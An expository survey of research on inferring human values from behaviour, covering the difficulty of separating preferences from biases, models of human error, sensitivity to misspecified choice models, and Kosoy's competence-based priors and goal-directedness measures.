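Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that a reasonable pair, made up of a person's values and the way they choose based on those values, takes much longer to describe than the simplest pairs that fit the same choices. A pair is reasonable if it agrees with human judgements about rationality. They have no formal definition of this, and point out that having one would probably solve the whole problem of inferring values.

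The main argument is that human errors are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. This effect, called anchoring, seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible decomposition of behavior into values and errors has to specify how large each such error is for each person and situation. The degenerate pairs don't need these details, because they treat people as never wrong, or as wrong in the same way at every step.

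*Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) uses an auction for chocolate in which the best strategy is to bid what the chocolate is worth to you. To use invented prices, suppose someone bids £5 after seeing a low number and £7 after seeing a high one. The chocolate may be worth £5 to them, with the high number pushing the bid up, or £7, with the low number pushing it down, or something in between. The two bids are the whole of the behaviour, and they don't determine which part is the error. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* claims more generally that a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than their complete policy does.

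However, containing more information does not always require a longer program. Every program that generates some behaviour contains more information than the behaviour itself, because it also specifies one way of generating it. Perhaps the shortest program for the cake-eater's behaviour consists of a reward function, a planning routine and a list of weaknesses. If so, the sensible pair can be read off that program with almost no extra code. The degenerate pairs would have to contain the same program to reproduce the behaviour, and would be a few bits longer.

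So the conjecture also needs the assumption that no short program can work out a person's biases from their policy. In the submitted version, Mindermann and Armstrong made an assumption of this kind part of a theorem. A reviewer called it strong and unjustified, but found the explanation in their reply convincing and raised the paper's score. The published version has the conjecture instead.

The other arguments that simplicity fails here are weaker. One is that people disagree about what counts as an error, so an observer who wants a particular standard has to specify it. Americans and Indians, for example, explain the same behaviour differently. People also disagree about which answers are rational in the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles where many people's answers can't both maximise expected utility, and some change their minds when they hear an argument for the other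 side. But picking one of a thousand equally simple standards takes only about 10 bits, and an observer who would be content with any of them can take the simplest. Still, 10 extra bits would favour a degenerate rival by about a thousand to one, all else being equal.

The remaining argument is that philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour and haven't found one. Mindermann and Armstrong call this indicative rather than a proof. It is weak evidence, since none of those people had a complete record of anyone's behaviour or were comparing programs by length. Physicists haven't finished their search either, and physics also has degenerate explanations. A "law" that history happens exactly as it did, with an empty starting condition, is at most slightly longer than the true laws and starting conditions. Most people still expect simplicity to be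 a good guide to the laws of nature. However, a physicist who only wants predictions can accept a strange division between laws and starting conditions, while a helper needs to separate values from errors.

A better reason to believe the conjecture may be that brains don't seem to consist of a reward function and a planner. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might describe neurons, or something else with no part that corresponds to values. If so, someone has to add the sensible decomposition to that program as an interpretation, which takes extra bits, though nobody has measured how many.

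### Looking inside the person

The theorems cover only evidence from behaviour. Two people who would act alike in every situation might still differ internally, and an observer who could see how they reach their decisions would have additional evidence.

Mindermann and Armstrong give an example from poker. Alice holds two kings, which with the cards on the table make a full house, and only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat her. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice decides to call. She may want his money. Or she may want Bob, and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot. These two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, and both can lead a rational person to call:

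| | Wants the money | Wants Bob to win |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates her chance of winning from | the cards | Bob's confidence |
| Calls if that chance is | above one half | below one half |

Someone who saw Alice play when she knew Bob's hand would know which she was, if they were willing to assume that she was rational there too. Someone who could read her thoughts as a program would also know, but they would have to trust that the part labelled as her chance of winning really estimates that chance. A brain has no such labels. Steven Byrnes asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would help, and guessed that it wouldn't unless one also had a function that takes the model and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases.

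Sometimes even complete knowledge of an agent's mechanism isn't enough to determine what it values. Armstrong describes a simple agent whose whole program is to press one button repeatedly until an outsider presses a switch, and then to press a second button instead. We could regard the switch as coercive brain surgery on an agent that wants to press the first button, as freeing an agent that always wanted to press the second, or as changing which of the two it enjoys.

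People have much more internal structure than this, so a theory of how brains represent value could be strong evidence against some decompositions. For example, if we can see a brain computing the value of a slice before the hand moves, the planner that ignores all rewards describes that brain poorly. Inspecting the brain can therefore get around the theorem, which compares decompositions only by their length and the behaviour they produce. It would still require an assumption about which brain signals show that a person values something, rather than craves it or is used to it.

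### Is this Hume's problem?

Mindermann and Armstrong read their result as an instance of the is-ought problem, David Hume's argument that facts alone never entail a conclusion about what ought to be. On their reading, behaviour is the "is", the person's reward function is the "ought", and the missing premise is an assumption about the planner. They call such premises normative assumptions.

The is-ought reading is more convincing for errors than for wants. What the cake-eater wants is arguably a fact about them, like what they believe, and only limited evidence makes it hard to infer. But to call a slice of cake a mistake, the observer needs a standard for how someone with those values should have chosen, and the disagreements over the Allais paradox suggest that more facts about behaviour won't supply one. *The Specification Trap* (2025) extends the is-ought claim to every method that learns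 from human choices or ratings. On that view, even the assumption that values take the form of a utility function is a normative commitment, which Mindermann and Armstrong share with the methods they criticise.

They don't conclude that inferring values is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree. Since simplicity and observation aren't enough for this, people must share some normative assumptions, and a machine could be given the same ones. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts the result and learns how people err from tasks where the rewards are known. This assumes that people err in similar ways on other tasks.

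An observer who assumes less about the planner can infer less about the person's values. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still finding out how to act well, and assumes only that their average loss compared with the best behaviour shrinks towards zero. In general, the observer can learn which action the person prefers in each state, but not how the other actions compare. If the learner is Boltzmann-rational, the observer can recover the rewards, with an error that depends on how often the learner visits each state. But a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would need exact estimates of its own rewards from the start, and almost no one who is still learning has those.

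## Modelling how people err

The observer has to assume something about the planner if neither more observation nor a preference for short explanations can separate a person's values from their mistakes. They can specify a particular bias, learn the planner from examples, or rely on what people themselves call a mistake. Any of these assumptions may be wrong, so it also matters how much a wrong one distorts the inferred values.

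### Writing the bias down

The model of temptation that Evans and colleagues applied to the doughnut shop uses hyperbolic discounting. Seen from a delay of d steps, the value of taking action a in state s is

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + expected value of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

where U is the undiscounted utility, k sets how impatient the agent is, and a′ is the action the agent expects to take next. The agent acts on the values at d = 0 and is Boltzmann-rational about them. A naïve agent assumes that its later self will weigh the options as it does now, so it predicts a′ using a delay of d + 1. A sophisticated agent knows that its later self will start again from a delay of zero.

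In one of their examples, Alice walks past the turning to a nearby doughnut shop, heads for a vegetarian café, and then eats at another branch of the doughnut shop, next to the café. Someone who simply wanted a doughnut would have gone to the nearer branch, and someone who simply wanted the café would have carried on to it. A naïve agent might take Alice's route. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a doughnut is worth 10 on arrival and −8 one step later, and the café is worth 2 on arrival and X one step later. The nearer branch is two steps away, the café is four, and k = 1.

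- At the start, the nearer branch is worth 10/3 − 8/4 = 1.3 and the café 2/5 + X/6. Alice heads for the café if X is above 5.6.
- At the door of the second branch, a doughnut is worth 10 − 8/2 = 6 and the café, one step further on, 2/2 + X/3. Alice gives in if X is below 15.

Without discounting, the café is therefore worth between 7.6 and 17 to her and the doughnut only 2. Her route shows that she prefers the café, although she ate a doughnut. Very noisy choices would also explain the route, so the inference depends on how much noise the observer considers likely beforehand.

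The full model also gives the agent beliefs, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule. For example, Beth takes a long route to the café. She may be avoiding the second doughnut shop because she knows she would give in, or she may have set out for a noodle shop on that road, not knowing it was closed. The observer infers the utilities, the beliefs, k, the noise and the type of agent together.

Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judges. When 120 people knew that the agent was well informed and had seen it choose the café before, they rated temptation as the most plausible explanation of both routes. Other participants, without this background, wrote their own explanations, and more of them mentioned false beliefs or a plain preference. The model's three highest-scoring explanations matched theirs. In a third experiment, 50 people saw the agent eat twice at the doughnut shop and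 once at the café, and 54% thought it preferred the café, close to the model's 0.59. But 54% is 27 people out of 50, so the result mostly shows that people don't just count meals. The agent was a path on a drawing, so it had no real preferences against which to check the answers. Agreement with the judges means that the model shares their assumptions, and Evans and colleagues themselves wanted a better standard.

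*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, explicitly models a different limit: people plan a little, act, and then plan again. With this model, an observer can infer a goal even from a failed attempt to reach it.

An observer who models human error may choose the wrong bias. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student has underestimated the work, as people usually do. An observer whose model includes only hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys long nights of writing, and a helper acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

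### When a bias makes people easier to read

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested how much it matters to have the right model of how people err in *Human irrationality*. They changed the equation that defines the value of a state, one part at a time, to produce short-sightedness, optimism, an illusion of control, loss aversion and other biases. They used only simulated agents, because real people's rewards are unknown and they could not have checked their inferences against them.

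An observer who knew the bias exactly could often learn more from a biased agent than from a rational one, because a rational agent may do the same thing whatever it wants. In 20 small random environments, every bias except loss aversion had this effect at some strength. In a driving simulation with four equally likely reward functions, a driver that planned seven steps ahead always merged between two other cars, so the observer's probability for the true reward function stayed at about 0.25. A driver that planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if it cared a lot about speed, and otherwise merged. With this driver, the observer's probability for the true reward function rose to about 0.5 (a geometric average over runs).

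An observer who treated biased agents as Boltzmann-rational often did worse than one who kept to the prior without watching them. One simulated agent was too short-sighted to notice a large reward further away, so it went to a small one nearby. An observer using the Boltzmann model can only explain this by inferring that the small reward is almost as valuable as the large one.

The assumed bias doesn't have to be exactly right, though. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann rationality. Even confusing two forms of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a short planning horizon, hurt inference less than ignoring short-sightedness altogether. This helps anyone who specifies a bias by hand, because they may know from psychology that people are impatient but not know the value of k for a particular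 person.

### Learning the planner from examples

An observer who doesn't know which biases to expect could try to learn them. Shah and colleagues used a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. It imitates value iteration, a standard way to solve an MDP, but training can make it reproduce a person's mistakes. The observer can then hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards until the network's policy matches what the person did.

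Any behaviour can be explained by any rewards if the planner is chosen to fit, so Shah and colleagues had to assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way on similar tasks. They also tried two further assumptions separately. In one version, the observer knows the rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 mazes, learns the planner from those, and infers the rewards for the other 1,000. In the other, the observer knows none of the rewards but assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. The network first learns to copy a simulated optimal agent, and training then adjusts the planner and the inferred rewards together.

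They tried both on twelve simulated demonstrators: an optimal one, five with biases, and a noisy version of each. The score is the reward that an optimal planner earns using the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Method | All twelve | Optimal demonstrator | Optimal with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
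| Network that learns from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Network that starts near optimality | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Exact planner, no learned biases | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

Among the networks, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. The learned planner had to start near optimality. Without that start, the average score was 2.6%, because nothing ruled out the negated explanation, in which the person works against their own rewards.

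Shah and colleagues nevertheless judged the approach impractical at the time. On the optimal demonstrator, the network scored about 11 percentage points lower than an exact planner, which they thought outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. Their figures support this only for demonstrators without noise. The exact planner scored over 96% on four of the five noiseless biased demonstrators, perhaps because an agent that eventually reaches the best square reveals that square's location, even if it takes a poor route. The exact planner did very badly on noisy demonstrators, and its average was well below that of either learned planner.

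A current network might lose much less accuracy than one from 2019. The assumption that people plan the same way across tasks is a more lasting problem, since the same person may plan carefully when handling money but not when meeting deadlines. And with real people, somebody must first decide what each person wanted in the training tasks.

### Deciding what counts as a mistake

In 2015, three years before Mindermann and Armstrong published their theorems, Christiano argued that we would still have to make that decision even with more data. In what he called the easy goal inference problem, the observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He thought even this problem was wide open.

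Christiano's argument starts from the fact that machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate. A perfectly accurate model of the cake-eater predicts that they will eat cake every evening. To choose better than the cake-eater does, a machine has to know which parts of their behaviour to keep and which to discard, and more accurate predictions don't provide that information. The result therefore depends mostly on the model of the person's mistakes, which researchers often treat as a detail. Christiano doubted that such a model would be any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. Looking for whatever the brain is "really" optimising doesn't help either, since the most likely answer is reproductive success, which isn't what people mean by their values.

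Christiano accepted that simple error models work in narrow domains where people behave almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another. He didn't expect them to work for designing a city or running a company. One reader replied that a machine without enough information about what someone wants could try to keep that person's options open. That would avoid some of the worst mistakes, but the machine would still need information about which options matter to them.

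Armstrong's response to the same difficulty is to state the missing normative assumptions openly and take them from people. When someone says that they, or somebody else, acted irrationally, the observer treats the remark as evidence about the planner. With a cake on the kitchen counter, the record of slices could not distinguish "cake first" from "weight first". Now let the observer also assume that a weight-first person expresses regret after 60% of slices and a cake-first person after 20% (more invented figures). If the person eats seven slices in a week and regrets five, the odds in favour of weight first become

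(0.6/0.2)⁵ × (0.4/0.8)² ≈ 61 to 1

An observer might use 40% for both, and so learn nothing, if they think people talk like this mainly because others expect it. The slices and the remarks can't show which observer is right. But the assumption is now a pair of numbers, which others can examine and dispute more easily than a complete theory of how somebody chooses.

The observer must also decide which judgements to trust. The cake-eater may plan in the morning to skip the cake, think at eight in the evening that it is well worth eating, and regret it at ten. People also regret sensible gambles that happened to lose, and the same person may give a different answer next month. Asking others helps only where they agree, and the 50 people who judged the doughnut-eater were almost evenly divided. But people do agree about many ordinary mistakes, such as walking to a shop that has closed, and a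 helper that corrected only those would be useful.

### How wrong the choice model can be

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, work out how much error in the assumed choice model can be tolerated. If the observer assumes model f but the person follows g, the error is tolerable when every reward function the observer might infer is within a distance ε of the true one. Potential shaping, redistribution and changes of scale don't affect this distance, which is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders.

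For Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models, the necessary and sufficient condition is that

g(R) = f(t(R))

for some function t that never moves a reward function by more than ε. In other words, the person must behave exactly as the assumed model would with slightly different rewards. If the observer wants the complete ranking of policies to be right, so that ε = 0, the only error that Skalse and Abate find these models tolerate is a wrong value for the noise constant. This agrees with the salad example, where changing β changed the size of the preference but not its direction.

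An observer who only needs to know the best policy can tolerate more error in the model of how people choose. The Boltzmann model then gives the right answer for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best action most often, whatever exact formula describes their choices. A diner who orders the better dish on 55% of evenings meets this condition, however much better the dish is, but a cake-eater who gives in on most evenings doesn't. An observer who assumes that people choose optimally can tolerate no error in that assumption, by either standard.

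Skalse and Abate also prove that the usual models don't tolerate any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities, however small. The walk home through the park shows how this can happen. The walker's true discount factor is 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.91 and infers a reward of −910 for reaching the park and 1,010 for getting home:

| Discount factor | Walk | Bus |
|---|---|---|
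| 0.91, as the observer assumes | −910 + 0.91 × 1,010 = 9.1 | 8 |
| 0.9, the true value | −910 + 0.9 × 1,010 = −1 | 8 |

With the wrong discount factor, these rewards explain the walking perfectly. A helper who later plans with the same rewards and the right discount factor will put the person on the bus, although the person prefers to walk and their true rewards are 0 for the park and 10 for home.

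But few observers would believe rewards that large. If the park's potential must lie between -5 and 5, the same error changes the value of the walk by at most 0.05, apart from its effect on the value of home. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true rewards are still allowed.

Another of their theorems covers small errors in the observed behaviour, such as those from a short record. A Boltzmann-rational diner with β = 1 who prefers salad by 0.01 orders it 50.25% of the time, and one who prefers burgers by 0.01 orders salad 49.75% of the time. Their behaviour is almost identical, but their preferences are at the maximum distance of 1. No choice model that varies continuously with the rewards can avoid such cases. Mistaking one diner's preferences for the other's is nearly harmless here, because neither cares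 much what they eat, but the distance ignores scale and so counts this as the worst possible mistake.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had reached a more hopeful conclusion. They too found that a tiny error in the choice model can cause a huge error in the inferred rewards, but only by constructing a person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions in the record. They then proved that the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most

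(2/c) × average divergence between the true and assumed choice probabilities

if choices respond smoothly enough to rewards. The constant c measures this smoothness. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a reward rises must not become more attractive again as it rises further. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that breaks this condition. The guarantee can also be very loose. For a noisy walker with two actions and rewards up to 10, their formula for impatience allows a divergence of about 44 when the observer mistakes 0.9 for 0.91, which rules out almost nothing.

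Hong and colleagues' experiments went better than the formula suggests. In three simulated mazes and a game of landing a spacecraft, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the error in the choice model. Ten people also played the game, and they tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these attempts, then mixed it in increasing proportions with a near-optimal player to make increasingly accurate models of the human players. With more accurate models, the observer's estimate of the landing pad's position was closer to the truth.

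Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. They also object that the distance between reward parameters is a poor measure of whether two reward functions lead to the same actions. In the experiments, the only unknown was a single number, either the value of a goal or the position of the landing pad, so the extreme rewards that misled the walker's helper could not arise.

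Suppose the cake-eater's reward for a slice is fixed at 1, so that the only unknown is the value of a lighter evening, which is really 2. If their discount factor is 0.9 and they always eat the cake, they must value a lighter evening at less than 2.11. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.91 puts the limit at 1.99, just below the true value, and one who assumes 0.99 puts it at 1.1. With one unknown, a small error about the person's patience leads to a small error about their values, which grows as the first error does. But the observer has already assumed that the person likes cake and doesn't mind being lighter, so they can't use this method to discover otherwise.

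## Priors that favour goals the person pursues well

To model a person's mistakes, an observer has to know what kinds of mistakes to expect. Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a prior that requires less knowledge. The observer still prefers simple goals, but instead of also looking for a short planner, they check how well the person's behaviour serves each goal. This adds to simplicity the assumption that people are fairly good at getting what they value. Mindermann and Armstrong said that this kind of normative assumption was missing, so it doesn't contradict their theorems. But it is one general assumption instead of a list of biases, and if people are competent enough, it deals with all the degenerate explanations at once.

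### Goal-directed intelligence

Kosoy wanted to know whether behaviour alone can show that someone is pursuing a goal. It isn't enough for the behaviour to be optimal for some utility function, since the greedy pair provides one for any behaviour. Any behaviour is also optimal for someone who believes that doing anything else leads to disaster. Kosoy's measure, goal-directed intelligence, excludes both cases by comparing lengths. A policy π has goal-directed intelligence of at least g if there are a utility function U and beliefs ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π, judged by U and ζ, satisfies

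K(π′) ≥ K(U) + D(ζ) + g

Here D(ζ) is roughly the number of bits needed to specify the beliefs, starting from the universal prior. A person scores highly if their goal and beliefs are short to describe but no short policy achieves as much as the person does.

Suppose that the rules of chess and the goal of winning take 1,000 bits to describe, and that any program that wins as often as a certain grandmaster takes at least 100,000 (the figures are invented). The grandmaster's g is then at least 99,000. The goal of playing exactly the moves this grandmaster would play takes about as many bits to describe as the grandmaster's own policy, say 120,000. That policy achieves the goal perfectly and takes no more bits to describe than the goal does, so g is about zero. Contrived beliefs fail too, because they also have to spell out the whole policy.

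This seems to have a problem, because "search through all the moves and pick the best" is a complete description of an optimal chess player. It is only slightly longer than the goal and the beliefs, so it would reduce g to almost zero. Kosoy's answer was to measure a program by a weighted sum of its length, the memory it uses and the logarithm of its running time, including memory and time used in preparation. A brute-force search over n bits then adds about as much to the sum as writing n bits into the program. She later realised that length alone is enough if the beliefs are the universal prior itself, because that prior is uncomputable and no program can act optimally on it.

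Changing the programming language changes g by at most a constant. If someone's g is in the thousands, a constant of 20 bits hardly matters. This is an improvement on the earlier situation, where a single bit could decide between a goal and its negation.

### Scoring competence against length

In 2022 Kosoy built a larger proposal on this idea, called Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance. An overview of it, *PreDCA*, gives a formula that turns the idea into a prior over utility functions. The observer imagines drawing policies at random and works out what share of them would do at least as well as the person:

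g(U) = −log₂ (share of random policies that do at least as well, judged by U)

weight of U = 2^(g(U) − K(U))

This formula uses g(U) to measure only competence, then subtracts the length of the goal. The two versions are closely related. If the observer draws policies from a simplicity prior, and the shortest policy that does as well as the person is n bits long, g(U) will usually be close to n.

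Here are four candidate goals for one person, with bits chosen for illustration:

| Candidate goal | Length K | Competence g | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real goal | 10 | 20 | 2¹⁰ = 1,024 |
| Do exactly what was done | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Constant utility: nothing matters | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| The real goal, negated | 11 | about 0 | 2⁻¹¹ = 1/2,048 |

A g of 20 means only about one random policy in a million does as well as the person. After dividing by the total, the real goal gets 99.9% of the probability. The person is even better at doing exactly what they did, but the bits needed to describe that goal cancel the bits it gains from competence. *PreDCA* gives the example of a table, which is extremely good at being exactly the table it is. Under a constant utility, every policy does equally well, so nobody can show competence. Under the negated goal, the person does about as badly as possible,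 so nearly every random policy does at least as well. Simplicity alone separated the real goal from its negation by one bit, and competence adds another 20.

Now suppose the person is less capable, so that one random policy in 256 does as well, and g is 8. The real goal's weight falls to 2⁻², or 1/4. "Do exactly what was done" now gets 57% of the probability, indifference gets 29%, and the real goal gets 14%. The real goal outweighs the contrived one only if g is greater than K, so the person's competence, in bits, must exceed the length of their values. This is easy for a 10-bit goal, but if human values take a megabyte to describe, the person needs more than eight million bits of competence. People make so many choices that this may be possible, but nobody has measured it.

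The dinner example shows how this differs from inference with a choice model. Suppose every sequence of ten orders is an equally likely policy, and the person orders salad seven times. About 17% of sequences contain at least seven salads, so the goal of eating salad has a g of 2.5. About 95% contain at least three burgers, so the goal of eating burgers has a g of 0.08. If indifference is again two bits shorter than either preference, the probabilities are 0.53 for salad, 0.37 for indifference and 0.10 for burgers.

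The observer didn't need to know how noisy the person is. But g can't fall below zero, so even if the person never orders a burger, a preference for burgers stays at least a quarter as probable as indifference. A Boltzmann model would have ruled out that preference early on.

### How much competence, and compared with what?

This prior works poorly for people who fail badly at their own goals. In the original cake example there are four possible policies, because the person can eat or skip in each of the two states. The patient person values a slice at 1 and a lighter evening at 2, starts out heavier, and gives in every evening. Under those rewards, the only policy worse than theirs is to skip when heavier and eat when lighter, because getting lighter takes ten evenings on average and a single slice undoes it. The other three policies, including their own, do at least as well as theirs, so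 g is 0.4. Under a reward for cake alone, only two do, so g is 1. Cake alone therefore has the higher g and is also the shorter goal, so the observer will conclude that this person doesn't care about their weight, which is the mistake that the models of temptation were meant to avoid.

The rest of the person's behaviour could correct this. If they also take the long way round to avoid the bakery and ask a flatmate to hide the cake, they are showing some skill at losing weight, so a goal that includes weight loss scores more bits. The prior can therefore recover a value that someone often fails to live up to, but only if they pursue it well elsewhere.

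The result also depends on how the observer draws the random policies. Suppose every sequence of yes-or-no choices is equally likely, and a person chooses well by their own standards 90% of the time. Their real goal takes 1,000 bits to describe, and a 10,000-bit program predicts everything they do, including their mistakes. Each choice adds about 0.53 bits of competence at the real goal, but 1 bit at the contrived goal of doing what the program does. After about 19,000 choices, the contrived goal overtakes the real one, and further observations increase its lead.

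A simplicity prior over policies prevents this, because the contrived goal's g is then only about as large as its K. But it also gives a fair amount of weight to the short program that searches for the best policy. That program does at least as well as the person, so the person's g can exceed K by no more than the length of a description of their beliefs, plus a constant. To give the real goal a large advantage, the observer has to penalise slow programs too, as Kosoy's measure does, and decide how many bits of penalty to assign to a given amount of computing time.

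The observer must also choose how to weigh competence against length. The formula weights them equally, but the argument doesn't require this. Among the four candidates, with g at 20 for the real goal, "do exactly what was done" beats the real goal by about a million to one if the observer counts each bit of competence twice. If each bit counts as half, the real goal wins, but only by 2 to 1 over indifference. Researchers could tune the weight on simple agents whose goals they know, though the best weight for those agents might not suit people.

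Under equal weighting, each additional bit of competence also doubles a goal's probability, without limit. That seems wrong for people, who are capable but far from perfect. A better rule might raise a goal's probability as competence increases up to a human level, then lower it as competence goes beyond that.

### Do capable agents have definite goals?

Even an observer who gets all these choices right may find several goals that a person pursues well. Kosoy conjectured that this stops mattering for sufficiently intelligent agents because, informally, they have well-defined goals and beliefs. Formally, suppose an agent has high goal-directed intelligence with respect to two different pairs of goals and beliefs. The conjecture implies that a helper that acts optimally on the wrong pair loses at most a small amount, judged by the right pair, and that this amount can be as small as we like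 if the agent is intelligent enough.

Kosoy presented the conjecture as contrary to Armstrong's claim that behaviour alone can't reveal preferences. A reader objected that it wouldn't let anybody infer a utility function, since two different functions can have the same optimal policy. Kosoy replied that a helper needs only to act in a way that serves the person, ideally better than the person can, and doesn't need the function itself. For example, someone might be acting as well as a human's computing power allows, and the aim would be to find out what they would do with more.

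That reply is convincing where the two functions recommend the same behaviour to the helper. But in the same exchange, Kosoy added that she thought her formal statement was false, although another version might work. The conjecture is still unproven, and it covers only very capable agents. Nobody knows whether humans would be capable enough.

A related difficulty came up in a discussion of *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, which describes PreDCA under its new name, Physicalist Superimitation. A reader asked whether one could change a utility function in places far from anything the agent does. The respondent conceded that a conjecture was false as stated, because setting the utility to zero after an action the agent never takes would leave the agent's behaviour optimal. That change might matter a great deal for a helper that can do things the person never could.

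### Finding the person in a model of the world

In the examples so far, somebody has handed the observer a list of the person's choices. A machine that learns about the world through cameras and text has no such list. It has to work out which part of the world is the person and what counts as that person's behaviour. According to *PreDCA*, the machine would do this as follows:

1. Find out which programs are running in the world. A program counts as running if the world would look different had the program produced a different output.
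2. Among those, look for agents that could have prevented the machine from existing. Kosoy calls them precursors.
3. Many programs could produce the same behaviour, so pick the one with the highest g − K, together with its utility function.
4. Keep only candidates that are in close causal contact with the machine when it starts, such as someone with their hands on its keyboard, and whose competence is in the human range.

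The machine then serves the utility function the person had before the machine started, so it gains nothing by changing what they want. The limit on competence is partly meant to exclude the superhuman beings in the malign-prior argument, whom the machine might otherwise mistake for the user.

The restrictions matter because g − K alone would often pick out the wrong thing. A chess program on the person's laptop has a much simpler goal than its owner and pursues it much better. Evolution could also score well, with reproductive success as its goal. The boundary of a person is also unclear. If someone relies on a phone reminder to take their medicine, an observer who counts the phone as part of them will find them more competent at staying healthy than one who doesn't. Kosoy has acknowledged having had no concrete plan for building a good enough classifier, and that the definition of a precursor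 might have serious gaps.

### Agents and devices

Before inferring a goal, an observer could ask whether the behaviour calls for one at all. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn this into a Bayesian test. A device is a direct rule from inputs to outputs. An agent has a goal and usually takes the best action for it. The test gives each kind of explanation a prior probability of one half, so that

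P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

where M_agent is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the goals and error rates under consideration, and M_device is the average over all the devices.

The informal examples come from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We could describe a falling stone as wanting to reach the ground, but we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws explain its motion better. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "heat when it's cold" and the goal "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally short. For a neural network that plays Go, a description of its goal of winning is far shorter than a list of its weights.

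Orseau and colleagues then moved a triangle around a small grid containing four coloured balloons. An agent's goal could be to reach any one of the balloons. The devices chose each move from the previous move and whatever was directly in front of them, which allows more than 100 trillion different rules.

| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Odds in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | device | hundreds of millions to 1 |
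| Went straight to a balloon | agent | about 900 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | agent | nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | device | about 12 to 1 |

The triangle's clumsy route to a balloon is the most useful result for inferring values. The triangle took almost twice as many steps as it needed, but the balloon was hard to reach, and no simple reflex would have led there. So an observer can recognise a goal behind imperfect behaviour if the task is difficult enough, as Kosoy's measure also implies. By contrast, the cake-eater's evenings alone give us little reason to infer a goal, because "eat cake when it's there" is a very short device. Not inferring a goal may be right if they eat from habit.

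The choice of prior can reverse the result. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. When Orseau and colleagues assumed a fixed goal, the device explanation was far more probable. When they allowed occasional changes of goal, the agent explanation was more probable, by an even larger margin. The result also depends on which goals are listed. If the list had included "run in circles", the agent explanation would have accounted much better for the triangle that ran in circles.

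Extending the test to all computable devices brings back the problem of the short search program. Under the universal prior, a device can contain a planner and a goal, so an agent's description is never much shorter than that of the device that imitates it. A prior that penalises slow devices avoids this, but if it does not penalise agents for the time they spend planning, almost anything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the penalty on the length of the goal. That may be reasonable, but the observer then has another weight to choose.

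### Measuring goal-directedness in practice

Kosoy's measure is hard to use because it requires a search over all utility functions. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, replace the search with sampling. For a policy π, they define

G(π) = P(π | random reward function) / P(π | random policy)

G is the chance of getting the policy π by drawing a reward function at random and finding an optimal policy for it, divided by the chance of drawing π directly. To reflect simplicity, the paper also uses sparse reward functions, which give rewards for only a few transitions. A classifier trained to tell the two kinds of policy apart can estimate G without listing any reward functions. If it gives π a probability p of having come from a reward function, then G = p / (1 − p).

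A diner can eat at home or go out to one of two restaurants. There are four policies, each specifying whether to go out and which restaurant the diner would pick when out. If rewards are random, each policy of going out is optimal a third of the time and each policy of staying at home a sixth of the time. If policies are instead drawn at random, each comes up a quarter of the time. So going out has a G of 4/3 and staying at home has a G of 2/3. Someone who loves eating at home looks less goal-directed only because going out leads to more options.

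Xu and Rivera found a similar pattern in 10,000 small random environments. The best clue that a policy came from a reward function was that it rarely stayed in the same state, and the next best was how many other states it could reach. They see this as a sign that the measure works, because earlier research had linked keeping options open to optimal behaviour. Their classifiers found it harder to tell sparse reward functions from dense ones, and didn't do it well enough. They also fine-tuned language models, scoring some on a single random token in each text and others on every token. A classifier could tell the two kinds of model apart from their internal activations, even on a different set of mathematics problems. But being trained on fewer tokens is only loosely analogous to having a simpler goal.

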